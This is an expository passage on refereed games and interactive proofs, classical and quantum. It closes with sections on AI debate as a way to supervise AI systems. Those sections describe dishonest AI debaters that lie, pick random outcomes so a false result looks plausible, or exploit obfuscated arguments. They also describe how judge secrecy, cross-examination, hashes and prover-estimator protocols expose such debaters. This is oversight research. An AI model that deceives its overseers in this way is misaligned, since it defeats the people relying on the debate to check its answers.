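
The referee must also *run* in polynomial time, so it can't draw questions for all of the circuit's exponentially many layers in advance. Because the questions for one layer don't depend on those for any other, the referee draws them only when it reaches that layer.

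In the last round, the referee also has to evaluate the extension of the wiring at one point for every layer. Kol and Raz show that polynomial memory is enough for this if the wiring follows a regular pattern. The referee may not have enough time, but it can get the values from the provers in two more rounds. In the first, it tells both provers the points and asks for the values. If they agree, the values are correct. If they disagree, the referee runs the one-round protocol for PSPACE in the second round to decide who is right. Revealing the points does no harm by then, because the provers have already given all the answers that the points are used to test.

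Kol and Raz also show how to avoid these two rounds. In the last of the r rounds, the referee asks each prover for the wiring's values along a curve or line that the prover already knows, so the referee need not reveal the point where the curve and line meet. The referee must also prepare, in advance, a separate set of questions for every disagreement that might arise. The number of sets is still polylogarithmic in s apart from the factor d^(1/r), but for s = 2¹⁰⁰ each prover would receive more than 10²⁵ of them. A proof about EXP doesn't require avoiding the two rounds, since they make no difference to a game that already has polynomially many.

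So EXP is contained in RG. The exponential-time algorithm for computing a game's value gives the reverse containment, so RG = EXP. The honest prover's running time is polynomial in s, so here it is exponential in n.

### The same protocol for everyday computations

The protocol also works for polynomial-time computations. If the input has N bits and the machine runs for a number of steps polynomial in N, then log s and log d are proportional to log N, and the whole exchange takes polylogarithmically many rounds and bits. For example, a computation of 2⁶⁰ steps on a billion-bit input needs about sixty halvings.

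*Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) scales Feige and Kilian's protocols down in this way. A polylogarithmic number of rounds and bits is enough for every problem in P, and a single round with polylogarithmically many bits is enough for every problem solvable with memory proportional to log N. These results correspond to those for EXP and PSPACE, with every quantity replaced by its logarithm.

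At this scale, the referee has no time to read the whole input, so the results show how little of it the referee needs. Aaronson and Wigderson derive a possible route to separating P from NP. A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true. If P equaled NP, a machine could decide in polynomial time whether an N-bit formula is satisfiable. A referee could then decide it too, by reading polylogarithmically many bits of the formula and exchanging polylogarithmically many bits with two competing provers who know all of it. Proving that no such referee exists would therefore prove that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved this.

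Kol and Raz give a similar condition for a smaller class, NC, which contains the problems with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. Two players, Alice and Bob, together act as the referee. Each holds half of the input, while the provers know both halves. The value of the input's extension at any point is the sum of a part that depends on Alice's half and a part that depends on Bob's, so they can compute it after one sends the other a single number. The one-round protocol then uses polylogarithmically many bits for every problem in NC. A problem therefore lies outside NC if every one-round protocol for it needs more.

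### Machines with an oracle

An oracle is a black box that answers yes-or-no questions about strings in a single step. Complexity theorists ask whether a result still holds when every machine involved can consult the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so a proof that works with every oracle cannot settle P versus NP.

The theorem that single-prover interactive proofs decide exactly PSPACE fails relative to some oracles. At the end of the sumcheck protocol, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point. If the polynomial comes from a formula that consults an oracle, the verifier may need the oracle's value at a point whose coordinates are not bits, where the oracle is undefined. Aaronson and Wigderson show that the proof works if the verifier can also consult a low-degree extension of the oracle.

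The catalogue entry *RG* lists the containment of RG in EXP as true with every oracle, but gives the equality RG = EXP only for machines without one. Aaronson and Wigderson say that the equality holds with every oracle, even though its proof also uses low-degree extensions. They explain that Feige and Kilian's protocol takes extensions only of the table of the machine's successive snapshots and does not turn the machine's rules into polynomials. They leave out the details, but the counting machine shows how such a protocol can work.

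The search ended with the provers agreeing about the fingerprint of step 5 and disagreeing about that of step 6 at the point (2, 3). The referee can now finish the game without a circuit:

1. A fingerprint is a weighted sum of the cells. At (2, 3), the weights are 2, −3, −4 and 6. The referee tells both provers the point and asks how much each half of the memory contributes. They agree about the left half and disagree about the right. Halving once more leads to the last cell, which contains 0 according to the no-prover and 1 according to the yes-prover.
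2. The last digit of the counter flips at every step, so the referee asks both provers for the last cell after step 5. The no-prover says 1, which is true. The yes-prover has to say 0, because otherwise its own claim about step 6 breaks the machine's rule.
3. The provers now disagree about one cell of a snapshot on whose fingerprint they agreed. The referee secretly picks another point on the line that it gave the yes-prover for step 5. It draws a new line through this point and the disputed cell, and asks the no-prover for the values along it.
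4. The referee tests the no-prover's reply at the secret point, against the polynomial that the yes-prover sent earlier. If the reply passes, the referee trusts its value at the disputed cell, which is 1. The yes-prover loses.

With 2¹⁰⁰ cells, the halving in step 1 takes about 100 rounds. If the disputed step consults an oracle, the referee also asks for the cells that contain the query. If the provers disagree about one of these cells, the referee tests it in the same way. Otherwise, the referee queries the oracle directly. The query is an ordinary string of bits, so the referee never needs an extension of the oracle. These steps would not work with a single prover, because halving a sum works only when another prover disputes it.

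The result assumes that all queries have polynomial length, and under that assumption no oracle separates RG from EXP. If the exponential-time machine could make exponentially long queries, it could make queries that the referee cannot. The provers could then claim anything about the answers, and it would be easy to construct an oracle that separates EXP from RG. Aaronson and Wigderson make the same point about PSPACE and single-prover proofs, and they regard such separations as trivial.

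### A fixed number of rounds

One round decides PSPACE and polynomially many rounds decide EXP, but nobody has determined what two, three or ten rounds decide. The corresponding classes contain PSPACE and lie inside EXP, and according to the catalogue entry *RG(k)*, very little else is known about them. Gutoski traces the question to Feige and Kilian's 1997 paper and considers it perhaps the most important open problem related to his work.

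With polynomially long messages and a fixed number of rounds, the search protocol handles only circuits of polynomial depth, all of which a single round can already decide. For example, if the messages in each round can cover a million layers, each additional round multiplies the depth that the referee can handle by about 500,000, so a circuit of depth 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would need more than fifty rounds.

With a slowly growing number of rounds, such as log n, the protocol handles circuits of depth about n^(log n), which is more than any polynomial. Circuits this deep may well decide problems outside PSPACE, though proving this would separate PSPACE from EXP.

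A better protocol might need far fewer rounds. Gutoski points out that nothing known rules out deciding all of EXP with three messages exchanged with each of two competing provers. For cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other, Feige and Lovász showed in 1992 that one round with two provers can replace any number of rounds with any number of provers. Compressing every game between competing provers to one round would imply PSPACE = EXP, but compressing it to three messages would not.

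## Replacing the messages with quantum ones

Every message so far has been a string of bits. If the referee is a polynomial-time quantum computer, it can exchange quantum states with the provers instead. QRG is the class of problems that such games decide with polynomially many rounds, private channels and a fixed error margin.

QRG contains EXP because a quantum referee can turn each message into ordinary bits by measuring it as it arrives, and then follow Feige and Kilian's protocol. It was harder to determine whether QRG contains anything more. Gutoski showed in 2005 that QRG lies inside both NEXP and coNEXP. *Short Quantum Games* conjectures that QRG equals EXP, and Gutoski and Watrous proved this in 2007 in *Toward a general theory of quantum games*.

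### States and measurements

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a 2 × 2 matrix, called a density matrix. Here are two examples:

- The *fair coin* has the rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2).
- The *even superposition* has the rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2).

The diagonal entries are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1, so a referee who only reads the bit cannot tell these two states apart.

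A different measurement can tell them apart. A measurement assigns a matrix P to each possible outcome. The outcome's probability is the sum of the products of each entry of P with the matching entry of the state (if the entries are complex, one factor in each product is conjugated). If all four entries of P are 1/2, the outcome has probability 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for the superposition.

The density matrix of n qubits has 2ⁿ rows, and its diagonal entries add up to 1. It must also be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, so that no measurement gives a negative probability. For a diagonal matrix, this means that no entry is negative.

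Suppose a prover sends one qubit and the referee tosses a coin to choose one of two tests. The prover wins the first test if the measured bit is 0 and the second if the outcome is P. Sending either 0 or the even superposition wins with probability 3/4, but sending a state halfway between them wins with probability (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854.

The prover therefore has infinitely many pure messages to choose from, and the best winning probability can be irrational. A quantum computation also doesn't split into separate branches until someone measures it. For both reasons, the exponential-time algorithm for classical games, which lists every possible play in a tree, can't be applied directly to quantum games.

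### Entanglement between opponents

Two systems are entangled if their joint state is not a mixture of separately prepared states. Entanglement can help teammates even when the referee is classical. In a well-known example, two teammates each receive a random bit and answer with one bit. They win if their answers differ exactly when both questions are 1. Without entanglement they win at most 75% of the time, but with it they can win about 85% of the time.

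Opponents gain nothing from sharing an entangled state. Suppose the yes-prover can guarantee a winning probability v when the provers share nothing. If they share a state, the yes-prover can ignore its half and play the same strategy. The no-prover's half then doesn't help it, because it could have prepared a qubit with the same density matrix itself. So the yes-prover still guarantees v, and by the same argument, the no-prover can still limit the yes-prover to v.

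However, a prover can become entangled with the *referee* during play, for instance if the referee sends it half of an entangled pair. An algorithm for judging quantum games has to account for this.

### A whole strategy as one matrix

Each of a prover's moves is a channel, a physical operation that turns any state into another state, even when it acts on only part of a larger system. A strategy for many rounds is a series of channels linked by a private memory of any size. *Toward a general theory of quantum games* replaces the series with one positive semidefinite matrix, in which the memory does not appear.

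Consider a prover that receives one qubit and sends one back. The rows and columns of its matrix stand for the question-answer pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. One strategy returns the qubit untouched, and another reads the bit and returns the result:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 0 |
| **01** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **11** | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

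The two corner entries away from the diagonal are 1 if the prover leaves the qubit alone and 0 if it reads it.

Suppose the referee sends the even superposition and uses P to check whether it comes back. The referee's side of the conversation is also a 4 × 4 matrix, here with every entry equal to 1/4. The probability of passing is again the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 4/4 = 1 for the prover that leaves the qubit alone and 2/4 = 1/2 for the one that reads it.

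The same rule works for any number of rounds. Let Aₖ be the matrix for the first k rounds, with A₀ = 1. A positive semidefinite matrix describes a possible strategy exactly when

Tr(Aₖ) = Aₖ₋₁ ⊗ I for every round k

Here Tr stands for summing over the answer in round k, and ⊗ I means the result does not depend on the question in round k. The equation therefore prevents a prover's earlier answers from depending on a question it has not yet received.

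For a classical strategy, the matrix is diagonal and its entries are the realization weights of the sequence form. The equation then becomes the familiar rule that the weights of a prover's possible answers add up to the weight of the sequence that led to the question. The quantum description adds the off-diagonal entries. The earlier prover with a 10-bit question and a one-bit answer had 2,048 weights, not counting the empty sequence. Its quantum counterpart has a matrix with about 4.2 million entries. In general, the number of entries is the square of the number of classical weights, so it is still a single exponential.

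### From a linear to a semidefinite program

A semidefinite program is like a linear program, except that some of its unknowns are positive semidefinite matrices instead of nonnegative numbers. Known algorithms solve such programs to high accuracy in polynomial time.

The yes-prover's winning probability is linear in each prover's strategy matrix when the other's is fixed. A general form of the minimax theorem therefore applies, and every quantum refereed game has a value. Lee and Johnson had already shown this for one-round games.

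To compute the value, fix the yes-prover's strategy A and combine it with the referee. This gives a matrix W(A) that determines how likely each strategy B of the no-prover is to win. The no-prover's best winning probability is the smallest number p for which

W(A) ≤ pQ,

where Q describes some referee's side of a complete conversation with the no-prover, and "≤" means that pQ − W(A) is positive semidefinite.

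The no-prover cannot do better than p. If we multiply the matching entries of B and W(A) and add, the total is at most p times the total for B and Q. The total for B and Q is exactly 1, because some conversation always takes place. *Toward a general theory of quantum games* proves that the no-prover can reach the smallest such p.

The algorithm can now treat A as unknown and minimize p over A and Q together. Both p and Q are unknown, so the program represents their product pQ as one matrix, much as a realization weight represents a product of probabilities as one number. The program has exponential size, so an exponential-time algorithm can solve it. This proves that QRG equals EXP. The survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) also states this equality, and *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) derives it from an algorithm that computes the value of a zero-sum quantum game.

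The linear program for classical games gives the exact value as a fraction, but the semidefinite program only approximates the value, which can be irrational. A close approximation is enough for a fixed error margin. An exact threshold of 1/2 would need a further argument, since the value might equal 1/2 or differ from it by less than the approximation error.

The same bound on p limits what two parties can do without a referee. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin by exchanging quantum messages, and both output heads with probability 1/2 when they play honestly. Let p be the highest probability with which a cheating Bob can make an honest Alice output heads, and let H be the matrix for her outputting heads. Then H ≤ pQ for some strategy Q that Alice could play. If she plays Q, an honest Bob outputs heads with probability at least 1/(2p).

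Either p or 1/(2p) is at least 1/√2, so one of the two can force heads at least 70.7% of the time. Kitaev first proved this limit by a different argument. The limit doesn't apply to provers with private channels to a referee, because the referee can combine their secret bits into a perfectly fair coin.

### One turn in polynomial memory

QRG(1) is the class of problems decided by games in which each prover sends the referee one quantum state and receives nothing back. Jain and Watrous proved in *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* that QRG(1) is contained in PSPACE. Their algorithm is a matrix version of multiplicative weights, the repeated-play method for estimating the value of classical one-turn games.

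The classical method keeps a weight for every message, which is impossible when there are infinitely many pure messages. The matrix version keeps one weight matrix for each prover:

1. Start each prover with a completely random state, whose density matrix is the identity divided by its number of rows.
2. For each prover, compute the matrix that gives its chance of winning with any message against the opponent's current state. Add this matrix to a running total.
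3. Multiply the total by a small number μ, take the matrix exponential, and rescale the result so that its diagonal adds up to 1. This is the prover's next state.
4. Return to step 2. After enough repetitions, average the states that each prover has used.

If all the matrices are diagonal, the exponential acts on each diagonal entry separately, and the method reduces to ordinary weights on classical messages. Otherwise, the order in which matrices are multiplied matters, and the exponential of a sum need not equal the product of the exponentials. The proof therefore uses the Golden-Thompson inequality. By this inequality, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the exponential of a sum is never larger than the trace of the product of the exponentials.

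If the two messages have a and b qubits, the algorithm takes

64 (a + b) ln 2 / ε²

repetitions, rounded up, to find strategies that are within ε of optimal. For two 1,000-qubit messages and ε = 1/8, this is about 5.7 million. The number depends on how many qubits the provers send, even though each has infinitely many pure states to choose from.

Rounding errors can grow by an exponential factor in each repetition. Jain and Watrous therefore compute with an error of at most (ε/2)e^(−8N²), where N is the number of repetitions. Numbers this precise need only polynomially many digits.

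The matrices are exponentially large, but a circuit of polynomial depth can carry out all the steps. As with classical one-round games, polynomial memory is enough to evaluate such a circuit.

### One round and a little more

Gutoski and Wu extended the matrix version of multiplicative weights to quantum games in which the referee finishes talking to the yes-prover before it turns to the no-prover. As with classical messages, one-round games are a special case, and the referee's two questions may even be entangled. QRG(2) is therefore contained in PSPACE. A quantum referee can also run the classical one-round protocol, so QRG(2) equals PSPACE.

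The algorithm describes the yes-prover by a series of density matrices, each giving the joint state of the referee's memory and the current message just after the prover has acted. The prover can change the message but not the referee's private memory. Applying the referee's next step to one matrix must therefore give the same memory state as the following matrix.

The multiplicative weights method does not normally enforce this condition. Gutoski and Wu let the algorithm use inconsistent series but penalize the yes-prover for every mismatch, heavily enough that it gains nothing from the inconsistency. At the end, they repair the series one matrix at a time to obtain a strategy that a prover could play.

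The repair must not let small errors grow too much. Under the usual measures of distance between quantum states, each step could turn an error δ into roughly √δ, so after ten steps even an error of 10⁻¹⁰²⁴ could grow to 0.1. The proof instead measures distance as an angle between states, for which the errors only add up.

Inside each repetition, the algorithm runs the same method again to find the no-prover's best reply, which can involve many rounds. The number of repetitions is polynomial but too large to be practical. For ten density matrices on 1,000 qubits and an error of 1/9, the outer loop alone takes about 59 trillion repetitions.

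The method requires the yes-prover to finish acting before the no-prover starts, so it does not apply to games that keep switching between the provers. A fast parallel method for all semidefinite programs would avoid this problem, but it would imply that every polynomial-time computation can run efficiently in parallel, which most researchers doubt.

Quantum messages might still reduce the number of turns a referee needs. According to *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations*, three messages are enough for any quantum proof with a single prover. Researchers conjecture that single-prover proofs with a fixed number of classical messages work only for problems in NP.

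Gutoski and Watrous studied games in which the yes-prover sends the referee one quantum message, and the referee then asks the no-prover one question. These games can decide every problem in PSPACE. Gutoski and Wu note that nobody knows whether this also holds with classical messages.

### Where the quantum bounds are loose

The table compares the classes for games with a fixed error margin. In QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, a single prover sends a quantum state as a certificate and a polynomial-time quantum computer checks it. The class coQMA contains the same problems with yes and no answers exchanged.

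| Length of the game | Classical messages | Quantum messages |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | S₂P | Contains S₂P, QMA and coQMA; lies inside PSPACE |
| One round | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any number of rounds with one prover, then with the other | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Three turns, or any larger fixed number | Between PSPACE and EXP | Between PSPACE and EXP |
| Polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |

The classical class for one-turn games lies inside ZPP^NP, far below PSPACE, the upper bound for the quantum class. Ghosh and Watrous narrowed this gap for two restricted games in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*. Their bounds use PP, the class of problems for which some randomized polynomial-time program answers yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is yes. That probability may be only slightly above 1/2.

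In the first restricted game, the yes-prover sends ordinary bits and only the no-prover sends a quantum state. Ghosh and Watrous show that every problem these games decide has the form "is there a string y that passes a PP test?" The string y is a short list of messages that does nearly as well as the yes-prover's best mixed strategy, as in Lipton and Young's argument for classical games. Lipton and Young count the opponent's pure strategies, but a quantum no-prover has infinitely many, so Ghosh and Watrous use a newer probability bound for random matrices, which makes the list's length depend on the number of qubits the no-prover sends.

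The test must check the no-prover's best probability of winning against the list, which is the largest eigenvalue of an exponentially large matrix. Raising the matrix to a high power makes this eigenvalue stand out. Suppose the no-prover sends 100 qubits and the eigenvalue is either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. The diagonal entries of the matrix's 101st power then add up to at most 2¹⁰⁰/3¹⁰¹ in the first case and at least 2¹⁰¹/3¹⁰¹ in the second. Each entry of the power is a sum of exponentially many positive and negative terms. PP is well suited to comparing such sums because it can detect even a tiny majority.

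In the second restricted game, both provers send quantum states, but the referee must measure the yes-prover's state first. It can then use the result to choose how to measure the no-prover's state. These games include the first kind, since measuring ordinary bits does not disturb them. The upper bound for these more general games is weaker. It reduces the problem to deciding whether more than half of all strings y pass a PP test.

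Under either restriction, the referee cannot measure the two states together. A quantum version of matching pennies requires such a measurement. Each prover sends one qubit, and the referee tests whether the two states are the same. Identical pure states always pass, and perfectly distinguishable states pass half the time. The no-prover wins if the states pass. Either prover can fix the yes-prover's winning probability at 1/4 by sending a fair random bit, so the value of the game is 1/4.

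This game is easy to solve because it is symmetric, but a general joint measurement lacks that symmetry. In 2020, PSPACE was still the best known upper bound for QRG(1), though Ghosh and Watrous thought it reasonable to conjecture that a stronger one exists.

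## Hiding the judge's randomness in an AI debate

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie.

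Both debaters read every statement, so the game is open. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and show that perfect play over polynomially many statements can answer any question in PSPACE. Their proof uses the formula game again. They offer this result as an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues treat hidden information mostly as a nuisance. A debater with limited computing power cannot work out everything its opponent might do, so even an open debate can behave like a game with hidden information. They suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. They also consider simultaneous statements, which would remove any advantage of going first or second, but they warn that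 the game may be noisier or harder to learn. The judge does not question the debaters separately in any of these variants.

### What to hide, from whom and until when

Suppose Alice defends a 300-page analysis and Bob attacks it. A judge who wants to use a secret must decide what to hide, from which debater and until when, and what check the secret will make possible.

The judge could hide its choice of pages to inspect until Alice hands in the analysis, then announce it to both debaters. This is a late coin, so it leaves the analogy at PSPACE. It is also a weak check here, because if one page is false, inspecting a random page will miss it 299 times in 300, while Bob can name the false page.

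The commitment can help even without coins. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed six of its pixels to a judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels.

If the judge questions Alice and Bob separately, it could ask Alice for a whole column of figures and Bob for a single figure in that column, then compare their answers. The judge must hide the position of Bob's figure from Alice until she has answered. Bob can know the position because a dishonest Alice faces an honest Bob, who will not tell her. With polynomially many rounds and a fixed error margin, secrets of this kind expand the class of problems the referee can decide from PSPACE to EXP.

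A judge can also hide a debater's own earlier answers from it. This is easy with language models, since the judge can put each question to a copy that has not seen the previous messages. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calls this cross-examination and credits Barnes and Christiano with showing that it extends debate to all of NEXP. That fits the 1995 classification, in which a forgetful yes-prover also raises the class to NEXP. However, the copies must follow one table of answers, because two honest copies that sample their answers with separate random numbers may contradict each other by accident.

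### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. If the calculation only keeps a running total, they can settle the disagreement without hidden information by repeatedly halving the run, as in the open game for PSPACE. After ten halvings, the judge checks a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method for any computation of T steps with memory S, and the judge's work is of order S log T. In this example, that work amounts to ten totals and one step, so hiding the judge's randomness would add nothing.

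Now suppose the calculation keeps 2²⁰ (about a million) account balances, and each step recomputes every balance from its old value and the old balances of two other accounts. The debaters disagree about one final balance. The table compares several ways to settle the dispute.

| Method | Rounds | What the judge reads | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving with full states | 10 | Over 10 million balances | A judge with time to read them |
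| Tracing one balance back, step by step | 1,024 | About 6,000 balances | A judge with patience for 1,024 rounds |
| Halving with fingerprints | Just over 30 | About 300 numbers | Test points that Alice does not know |
| Halving with hashes | Just over 30 | About 160 hashes and a few balances | Debaters who cannot find two states with the same hash |
| A stored record | 1 | One location and four balances | Storage for a billion balances that Alice cannot alter |
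| Fresh copies of Alice | 2 | One location and four balances | Copies that cannot communicate and answer consistently |

The disagreement is traced back one step at a time, as with single memory cells, to the starting balances, which the judge can look up.

The fingerprint method is the search that leads to EXP. Alice receives the lines, and Bob receives the secret points. The low-degree extension of 2²⁰ balances has 20 variables, so Alice describes its values along each line with 21 numbers, and Bob replies with one number. Each halving therefore takes 22 numbers, and ten halvings take 220. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, a false reply from Alice matches the true value at the secret point with probability below 10⁻¹⁷. Up to 20 more halvings then isolate one disputed balance, as in the counting machine example.

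The saving depends entirely on the state being large. With four accounts, each halving would take three numbers from Alice and one from Bob, which is as many numbers as there are balances.

With a stored record, Alice writes down every balance after every step, about a billion in all. Bob names one that breaks the rule, and the judge reads it along with the three it came from. Fresh copies of Alice can instead give the judge those four balances without anyone storing the record. No copy knows what the others have been asked, so each answer can depend only on its own question, and Alice's answers to all possible questions define a complete record.

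So hiding the judge's randomness helps only if the state is too large for the judge to read, but that condition is not enough. With 1,024 steps, fingerprints mainly reduce the number of rounds. They become essential if the run has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for anyone to trace one at a time or store, and the designer doesn't want to rely on either limiting the debaters' computing power or erasing their memory.

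### Commitments instead of secrets

Real AI systems have limited computing power, which makes the hash method possible. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. A debater hashes each balance, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues for 20 levels until a single 32-byte string remains. That string, the root, commits the debater to all the balances.

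1. The debaters publish their roots after 512 steps. If the roots match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Ten halvings lead to a step before which the roots agree and after which they differ.
2. Each debater reveals the two hashes from which it computed its later root. At least one of them must differ between the debaters, and the judge follows that branch down. After 20 levels, it reaches a single disputed balance.
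3. The judge asks for the three old balances that determine the disputed one. Each comes with the 20 neighboring hashes that connect it to the root on which the debaters agreed.
4. The judge applies the rule to the three balances and sees who was right.

Both debaters can watch all of this. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the approach as refereed delegation of computation, for a customer who hires two servers and trusts neither. According to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), refereed delegation is simpler and much more efficient than methods for checking a single untrusted server, and one such protocol is used commercially to give competing agents an incentive to be truthful.

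The method does not work for the complexity classes in earlier sections, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same root and switch between them. In an actual debate, the choice is between trusting a hash function and trusting that two AI systems cannot learn each other's questions. Cryptographers have studied the security of hash functions for decades, while keeping the questions secret depends on how the developer runs the systems and may be harder to guarantee.

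### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge in an open debate needs to read very few bits, including bits of the question. A designer who wants to save human reading time therefore has little to gain from making the judge's checks secret or random.

The method applies the stored-record idea to the judge itself. Alice writes out every step of the procedure the judge would have followed, and Bob names one step that is wrong. If the procedure is a circuit with m gates, the judge reads the log₂ m bits that give Bob's location and three bits of Alice's record. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. So a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the input. Conversely, that many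 bits are enough only for problems in this class.

As an example, the paper gives a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, whatever the problem. That is close to the minimum, but the number the theorem guarantees depends on the size of the judge's procedure, and would be 43 for a procedure with a trillion gates.

Letting the judge toss coins while it reads barely reduces the number of bits it must read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, a judge that may err a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. This is compatible with the result of Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, whose referee reads only a constant number of bits, because they count only bits of the transcript and let the referee read the whole question.

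Nobody has found an efficiently solvable problem that requires the judge to read noticeably more than this minimum, and finding one would be a breakthrough. A problem in P that required reading log₂ n + 6 bits would also require circuits with at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### When some of the steps are human judgements

The steps of a calculation follow fixed rules, but some steps in an AI debate may be questions that only a person can settle, such as "does this study have a serious flaw?" Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that the debaters can predict and the judge can consult, though each query takes human effort. As they note, competing provers can work with oracles for which the usual single-prover proofs fail. The 2026 paper *How to Avoid Debate* returns to a single prover and gives efficient protocols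 for some computations that consult an oracle.

Kol and Raz's protocol for EXP needs a circuit's wiring and gates to be written as polynomials, and human judgement has no such form. The version Aaronson and Wigderson describe avoids this requirement because it queries the oracle directly once the dispute has been narrowed to one step. In principle, that version could still work if a step consisted of asking a person.

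Fingerprinting would still require both debaters to write every intermediate state in exactly the same symbols. If two honest debaters summarize an argument in slightly different words, their fingerprints will almost certainly differ, just as they would if one of them had lied. Hashes have the same drawback. Both methods therefore suit parts of an argument with a fixed format, such as code, tables or formal proofs, much better than prose.

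People also answer the same question differently on different occasions. This is a problem because, as Irving and colleagues noticed, the halving method fails for simulations with random steps. A dishonest debater could pick the outcome of each random step so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues solves this by hiding a little information. At each random step, Alice states the probability p of a "yes". Fresh copies of the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers, keeps the fractional part, and records a "yes" if the result is at most p. If either number is uniformly random, so is the result, by the same argument as for the exclusive-or of two provers' coins. Alice therefore cannot choose the outcome. If Bob thinks p is wrong, he can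 stop the debate, and the judge then asks human raters.

Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because people would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, she wins when the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Alice's allowed error depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the overall answer is to human judgement. If every probability of a human "yes" shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol allows Alice an error of at most 1/600, and the judge collects about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. A practical version would need a much looser tolerance.

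### What the honest debater must compute

Hiding the judge's randomness can help the judge catch a lie, but it doesn't help the honest debater work out the right answer. In the protocol for EXP, the honest prover needs exponential time. If another protocol had efficient honest provers for all of EXP, a randomized program could decide the same problems efficiently by running both provers and the referee itself. Most researchers believe that this is impossible.

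*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a similar objection to the original analogy. Even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, so the paper puts learning at the center of research on supervising AI systems. If the debaters can't solve PSPACE-hard problems, raising the judge's limit to EXP gains nothing in practice. The versions of these protocols for polynomial-time computations are more relevant.

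Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call their model doubly-efficient debate. In it, the honest debater runs in polynomial time even if the liar has unlimited computing power. For a deterministic computation of T steps, the honest debater's work is of order T log T, little more than running the computation. The judge asks a person only a constant number of questions. But Alice must be able to write out an argument that a person could have checked in full, given enough time.

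Without such an argument, a liar can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims it is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that she is lying. But Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob must point to an interval that contains one, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

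Fingerprints would not help Bob. To expose a false table of factors, he would have to supply the value of the true table's extension at the secret point, and that value depends on where the factors are.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task, so that he no longer has to locate the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
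2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice says whether Bob's previous estimate was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities bear her out and loses if they point the other way.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

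Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. In general, Bob can use limited extra computation to choose probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth.

The protocol needs very little secrecy. Its random outcomes are late coins, because it draws them from Bob's probabilities after he has stated them. It hides information only in the last round, when it asks Alice for the supporting evidence without showing her the rest of the debate, so that she can't tailor the evidence to the dispute.

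Alice can prove a true claim in this way only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only small changes in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fixed ρ. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, after three researchers found an error in the original theorem and joined as authors.)

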